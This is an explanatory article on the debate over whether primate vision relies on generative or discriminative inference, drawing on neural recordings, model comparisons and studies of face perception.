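The generative view starts from the ambiguity of images. People can see much of the shape of an object completely covered by a cloth, and they see solid shapes in photographs reduced to pure black and white. The MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum demonstrated this at the event by putting a wavy filter over the video of his own talk, and his face remained recognisable. No one can learn a separate rule for every combination of object, covering, lighting and filter, but a model of how these causes produce images could handle new combinations. It could also adapt with little relearning. Walking outdoors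 changes which light sources are common, p(z), but not how light forms an image, p(x|z), so a system that stores the two separately has to update only p(z).

### A quick guess and a slower check

Many researchers now expect primate vision to combine discriminative and generative processing. In one proposal, discriminative steps first reduce the image to useful features, and generative inference then explains those features instead of every pixel. Peters and colleagues cite a 2023 study of objects under cloth in which a model of this kind matched people better than purely discriminative or purely generative models did. But they doubt that the visual system splits cleanly into a lower discriminative part and a higher generative one.

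Another proposal is that a feedforward pass makes a first guess, which a generative model then refines if the image is difficult and there is time. In the earlier example, where x is z plus noise and both have variance 1, the best estimate of z for an input of 2 is 1. Suppose the first guess is 1.4. It predicts an input of 1.4, so the prediction error of 0.6 pushes the estimate up, while the prior pulls it towards zero with a strength of 1.4. The net pull is −0.8. If each step moves the estimate by a quarter of the current net pull, it goes to 1.2, then 1.1, then 1.05. Recordings from such a system would look discriminative just after the image appeared and generative a little later.

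The brain's strategy may also depend on the source of the uncertainty. In the abstracts for the Vision Sciences Society's 2023 symposium *How does the brain combine generative models and direct discriminative computations*, Divya Subramanian describes two macaques that judged whether a scene had shifted during an eye movement. When the uncertainty came from their own movement, they relied on prior expectations, consistent with Bayes' rule. When it came from noise in the image, they did the opposite, which suggests a discriminative strategy. The activity of neurons in the frontal eye field, an area that receives both kinds of signal, predicted only the second behaviour.

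*Bidirectional predictive coding* (2025) identifies only a few models that explicitly combine the generative and discriminative approaches in enough detail to test. The first is the Helmholtz machine, a forerunner of the variational autoencoder.

### Recognition within 200 milliseconds

Thorpe and colleagues found in 1996 that people can classify a photograph within 150 to 200 milliseconds. People can also extract meaning from images that appear for 50 milliseconds or less before another pattern replaces them. Difficult images take longer, and people make more mistakes when they have to hurry.

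On the discriminative reading, such speed leaves little time for signals to travel back and forth. The replacement pattern also seems to block feedback while the feedforward signal continues, yet people still recognise the images well above chance. Slower responses to difficult images are compatible with this reading, because activity may take longer to build up at each stage. The networks that best match human accuracy and reaction times are discriminatively trained, though often recurrent.

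On the generative reading, the fast experiments used clear images, for which a prior hardly matters. In the numerical example, reducing the noise variance from 1 to 0.01 raises the correct weight from 0.5 to 0.99, so ignoring the prior would change the estimate by only 1 per cent. Difficult images take longer because the system needs more rounds of inference.

The speed of recognition is evidence against any theory in which every act of recognition requires several rounds of top-down comparison, but it is compatible with a quick guess followed by refinement. The delay for difficult images fits either kind of iteration.

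### Completing hidden objects

When a fence hides part of a dog, people perceive the dog as continuing behind it. Some neurons in monkey V1 respond as if a hidden edge were visible, usually after a slight delay. The visual system often fills in the hidden part by simple rules, such as continuing a line or making a shape symmetrical, even when the result conflicts with what the viewer knows about the object.

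A generative account explains the response as a belief passed down from higher areas, for example that there should be an edge here if the object is a dog. Perceptions that conflict with what the viewer knows are harder to explain, since consistent inference would use all of that knowledge. Peters and colleagues suggest that the brain may not revise some low-level conclusions in light of higher-level ones.

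On the discriminative account, a recurrent network trained to name objects could learn connections between detectors of aligned edges, because filling in gaps helps it recognise the objects. Peters and colleagues say one could call this "emergent local generative inference". It would be emergent capture on a small scale, limited to which edges tend to occur together.

Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, show how connections of this kind can arise from natural images. Their model of V1 describes an image as a sum of small features, each with a strength z, and infers the strengths by minimising

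(reconstruction error)/2σ² + γ × (sparsity penalty + ½ zᵀMz)

Here σ² is the noise variance, γ sets the weight of the prior, and the matrix M records which features go together. If γ is 1, two features each have strength 1, and their entry in M is −0.5, the last term lowers the total by 0.5. Under the prior, the combination is then e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65, times as probable as it would be without the interaction.

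Yun and colleagues trained the model to remove noise from photographs. It learned excitatory connections between features that lie roughly along the same line, much like the horizontal connections in V1 between neurons with similar preferred orientations. The model restored long contours in very noisy images far better than a version without M. Many of its units also stopped receiving input from the image and seemed to enforce consistency among the others.

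The model is generative by design, but its training makes the generative and discriminative readings harder to separate. Estimating a clean image from a noisy one is a conditional task, yet the best correction reveals the slope of log p(x), as in the denoising autoencoder of Nguyen and colleagues. A classifier might learn the same connections if cleaning up contours helps it name objects, but Yun and colleagues didn't train one to test this.

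### Activity in the dark

Visual cortex stays active in complete darkness, and the structure of this spontaneous activity resembles that of the activity images evoke. Berkes and colleagues reported in 2011 that the resemblance grows after an animal first opens its eyes, until spontaneous activity is statistically indistinguishable from average evoked activity.

Generative theories predict this match. If neurons represent p(z|x), they should represent the prior, p(z), when there is no input. In a well-calibrated model, the prior equals the average of p(z|x) over all the images that the animal sees. In World 2, for example, both are 0.74 for teddies. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) describes one version of the theory, neural sampling, in which activity in each short stretch of time is a sample from the brain's posterior. If an animal had learned World 2, its neurons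 would then represent a teddy 74 per cent of the time when its eyes were closed.

On the discriminative reading, the activity comes from noise in the retina, the neurons and the synapses. Learned connections give this noise a structure that changes as the connections change. Peters and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether the resulting activity would match average evoked activity, or whether the match would improve with experience.

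The match favors the generative reading because that reading predicts a particular relationship, while the noise account predicts only some structure. But the match isn't conclusive, because a system that replayed stored patterns of activity at random would also produce it, without using a prior to interpret anything.

### Responses in primary visual cortex

Feedforward deep networks give the best predictions of average firing rates in V1. Researchers either fit these networks to V1 recordings or use the lower layers of a network trained to classify objects. This suggests that V1 works like the first stage of a classifier, and that whatever these models miss may be biological detail that matters little for inference.

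Generative models also explain other properties of V1. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a simple generative model of natural images learns features like those V1 neurons respond to. The model also predicts that neurons with similar features should suppress each other, because once one neuron accounts for an edge, the other isn't needed to explain it. A 2019 experiment found evidence of this suppression. Neural sampling accounts for much of the variability in V1's responses, including how that variability changes with the image.

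These successes concern different measurements, so one isn't direct evidence against the other. A classifier layer that predicts the average response doesn't predict the variation around it. The same circuit can also fit both descriptions. Peters and colleagues cite a recurrent network that other researchers had optimised to draw samples from a generative model's posterior. That network is a special case of a family of circuit models that are also compatible with the discriminative framework.

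### Why one sign is not enough

Supporters of each framework can explain the main finding in all four observations by adding an assumption, and they can explain the brain's wiring the same way. About two thirds of possible pairs of visual areas are connected, usually in both directions. Feedback could carry expectations, as generative theories propose, but it could also direct attention or help the feedforward path learn.

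Mental imagery shows the problem especially clearly. Most people can imagine a scene, and doing so activates visual cortex, so the visual system can generate something. But people with aphantasia, who report no mental images, see normally. Imagery might use a generative model that people also need for seeing, or other parts of the brain might use visual cortex for purposes other than seeing.

Peters and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare complete models with the brain. A complete model specifies the representations, the procedure that updates them and the resulting behaviour, and the same version must fit all three. For example, if a component stores how common dogs are, a change in their frequency should alter both the component's activity and the animal's guesses about half-hidden shapes. Imagery or the detection of unusual images would be relevant if it involved the same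 component. Testing this requires fast recordings from at least two areas at once, because different procedures can reach the same final answer. It also requires showing models and animals the same lifelike scenes, whose hidden causes the experimenter controls.

The neuroscientist Doris Tsao has suggested a more direct experiment, isolating the feedback pathways to study what they do without input from the eyes. She pointed to patients in whom surgeons had cut part of the connection between the brain's hemispheres. When researchers showed the word "knight" to only the right hemisphere, the patients described a scene with knights, though they were not aware of the word. Others in the collaboration doubted that isolating these pathways would reveal what they do in normal vision.

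### Practising on systems with known designs

Peters and colleagues propose testing these methods on artificial systems before trying them on a brain. Researchers would build some systems within the discriminative framework and others within the generative one, then try to tell them apart by observation and experiment. If the methods fail on systems where the answer is known, they can't be trusted on a monkey's brain, where it isn't.

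*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) had already reported discouraging results from a related test. It replaced brain recordings with the activations of known networks and applied the standard methods for comparing models with brains. The right architecture was always among the six candidates, and the activations contained no noise. Even so, one method, which fits a linear regression from a candidate network's activations to each recorded unit, ranked the wrong architecture first for several layers. It matched layers of ResNet18, a feedforward network, best with the recurrent network CORnet-S, so a researcher would have wrongly inferred recurrent connections. Another measure always ranked the right architecture first, sometimes narrowly. But when Han and colleagues left out the exact architecture and asked only whether the target was convolutional or a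 transformer, the scores of convolutional networks and transformers overlapped in many layers.

Han and colleagues varied the architecture but not the goal. They found that the older network AlexNet predicted recordings from macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet trained from a different starting point. Researchers may therefore be close to the limit of what they can learn from regression scores.

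*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated zebrafish with known circuitry. An automated search found models that predicted held-out activity extremely well but failed on new kinds of stimuli. Information about the wiring helped the search recover the actual mechanism.

Kuo and Walker (2026) address a question closer to the dispute in *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes*. They ask whether early visual neurons encode the likelihood of each hidden state, leaving the prior to later areas, or already encode the posterior. Their experiment would show an animal the same stimuli in two contexts with different priors and signal which context applies. The two contexts could be World 1 before and after the earlier change in the prior, when teddies fell from 50 to 20 per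 cent of bears. Neurons that encode the likelihood would respond to a small image in the same way in both contexts, while neurons that encode the posterior would respond differently, because the probability of a teddy is 0.80 before the change and 0.50 after it.

Kuo and Walker propose to detect the difference by training one decoder to read out the likelihood and another to read out the posterior. If the neurons encode only the likelihood, the posterior decoder can't distinguish the contexts. When the contexts are equally common, its best output for a small image is 0.68 in both. The likelihood decoder does better because the researcher multiplies its output by the known prior. The two priors must differ enough to change the responses but overlap enough for the same stimuli to occur in both contexts. Kuo and Walker derive a formula for the best compromise, and in simulated populations of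 each type it accurately predicted the gap between the decoders' scores. They also show that existing recordings from a single context can't settle the question.

Even a clear result would apply only to the recorded neurons. If V1 encoded the likelihood, other brain areas could still combine it with a prior.

In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original proposal because their six networks shared an architecture and differed in goal and training images. They trained three copies of each network: one to supply simulated judgments during the search for useful test faces, one to serve as the model for comparison, and one to check whether the method could recover the source of a set of judgments. Different networks often made similar predictions for randomly chosen faces, but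 their predictions differed clearly for pairs of faces selected to make them disagree. Still, a list of candidate networks may not include anything like the human visual system.

### What people's judgments of faces favour

Guo and colleagues then showed such faces to 864 people, who arranged pairs by how similar the two faces looked. Of the six networks, two identified people, one from photographs and the other from computer-rendered faces. Two were variational autoencoders, trained on the same two kinds of image. The inverse-rendering network estimated the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind a rendered face. The sixth network named objects in photographs.

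| Test faces, in pairs chosen to divide the networks | Networks that matched people best |
|---|---|
| Rendered, seen from the front | Inverse rendering and the three trained on photographs |
| Rendered, in varied poses | Inverse rendering and the autoencoder trained on photographs |
| Photorealistic | Face identification and object naming, both trained on photographs |

Inverse rendering, face identification from photographs and object naming tied for first when Guo and colleagues pooled all the conditions, including randomly chosen faces. All six networks fell well short of the consistency among people. The networks tended to do best on faces like those they were trained on, so some of the differences between them may reflect familiarity rather than the goal.

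Guo and colleagues conclude that human face perception may both infer the causes of an image and extract features that distinguish faces. But the inverse-rendering network was trained on pairs of x and z to output z from x, so in the terms used here its goal was p(z|x). As with the earlier network trained on examples from a decoder, a generative model supplied the data, but the network didn't have to represent how common any face is. The autoencoders were the only networks with a generative goal, and they did worse overall. The study therefore supports the idea that people represent the causes of an image, but not the idea that they represent the joint distribution.

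Recordings from face patches, areas of macaque cortex that specialise in faces, allow a similar distinction. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes neurons there that match single units of a variational autoencoder. It also describes a model that separates shape from illumination and predicted responses better than feedforward classifiers did. The thesis interprets these results as a sign of something like a generative model. Tsao, whose laboratory studies face patches, had written in her abstract for the 2023 symposium that experimental evidence for a generative model in the visual system was still lacking.

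### What neurons share after learning

Since then, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) have reported what they consider strong evidence from monkeys in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*. They tested how learning a task changes the redundancy of neurons, on which the two sides make opposite predictions. On the classic discriminative view, learning should make neurons less redundant, so that together they carry more information. If neurons represent posterior beliefs, learning should make them more redundant, because each one comes to reflect what the others have detected.

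Two macaques learned to distinguish horizontal from vertical patterns in a noisy film and, either before or after that, one diagonal from the other. Over weeks of training, Liu and colleagues recorded from dozens of neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area. They measured how much information the responses carried about the orientation, then measured it again after shuffling the trials separately for each neuron to remove any correlations between neurons. The redundancy is the shuffled total minus the real total. Suppose two neurons each carry 1 unit of information before training and 2 units afterwards. The shuffled total rises from 2 to 4. If the neurons now share some of their information, the real total might rise only from 2 to 3. The redundancy would then rise from 0 to 1, even though the pair carries more information than before.

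The recordings followed this pattern. Redundancy started near zero and rose in both tasks for both monkeys, until about half of the average neuron's information was redundant. The real total also rose in three of the four cases. Redundancy did not consistently increase in the same neurons when the monkeys only had to watch similar patterns, which is evidence against a permanent change in the feedforward path. After learning, redundancy also grew within single trials, as it would if early frames create expectations about later ones. In one case it grew only within the first 450 milliseconds.

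Liu and colleagues conclude that sensory processing reflects generative inference. The result supports this conclusion because the theory had predicted it. The result is also hard to reconcile with the view that learning removes redundancy, but that view is only one discriminative theory. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a recurrent network that accumulates evidence can spread information among its units in a mathematically similar way. They prefer top-down feedback as the explanation because the effect depended on performing the task. Training a recurrent network only to choose the right orientation, and measuring its redundancy as it learned, would show whether a discriminative goal can produce the same result.

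*Changes in tuning curves, not neural population covariance, improve category separability* (2025), a conference abstract about learning in V4 and inferior temporal cortex, may be compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding, though it seems at first to conflict with it. According to its title, categories become easier to tell apart because of changes in what individual neurons respond to, not in how they vary together. Liu and colleagues also attribute the gain to individual neurons and regard the correlations as a by-product.

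### Do the labels suit a brain?

Some researchers suspect that whether primate vision is generative or discriminative is the wrong question. The brain may perform inference in a way that resembles no model from either framework, in which case looking for a label would distract or mislead them. At the 2021 event, Kim Stachenfeld of DeepMind asked whether "generative" and "discriminative" were the right terms, and Peters warned against taking them too literally.

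The brain may not use the hidden variables that a researcher writes down, such as the size and distance of a bear. If it doesn't, the researcher can't find a joint distribution over those variables in it. Both frameworks can also accommodate results that seem to count against them. A supporter of the generative view can blame a mistaken prior or an approximate procedure when perception falls short of the Bayesian ideal, and a supporter of the discriminative view can add recurrence when perception does better than a feedforward network.

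Peters and colleagues answer that the two frameworks capture something fundamental about learning and inference in any system, so they can supply useful abstractions and many models to test even if the brain implements neither literally. This answer is convincing when a label yields a testable prediction. The rise in redundancy in V4 was predicted in this way, and the finding would still be informative if neuroscientists stopped using the word "generative". The answer gives less support for applying a single label to the whole visual system, which may use a prior for one source of uncertainty and a direct mapping for another, as Subramanian's monkeys seem to have done.
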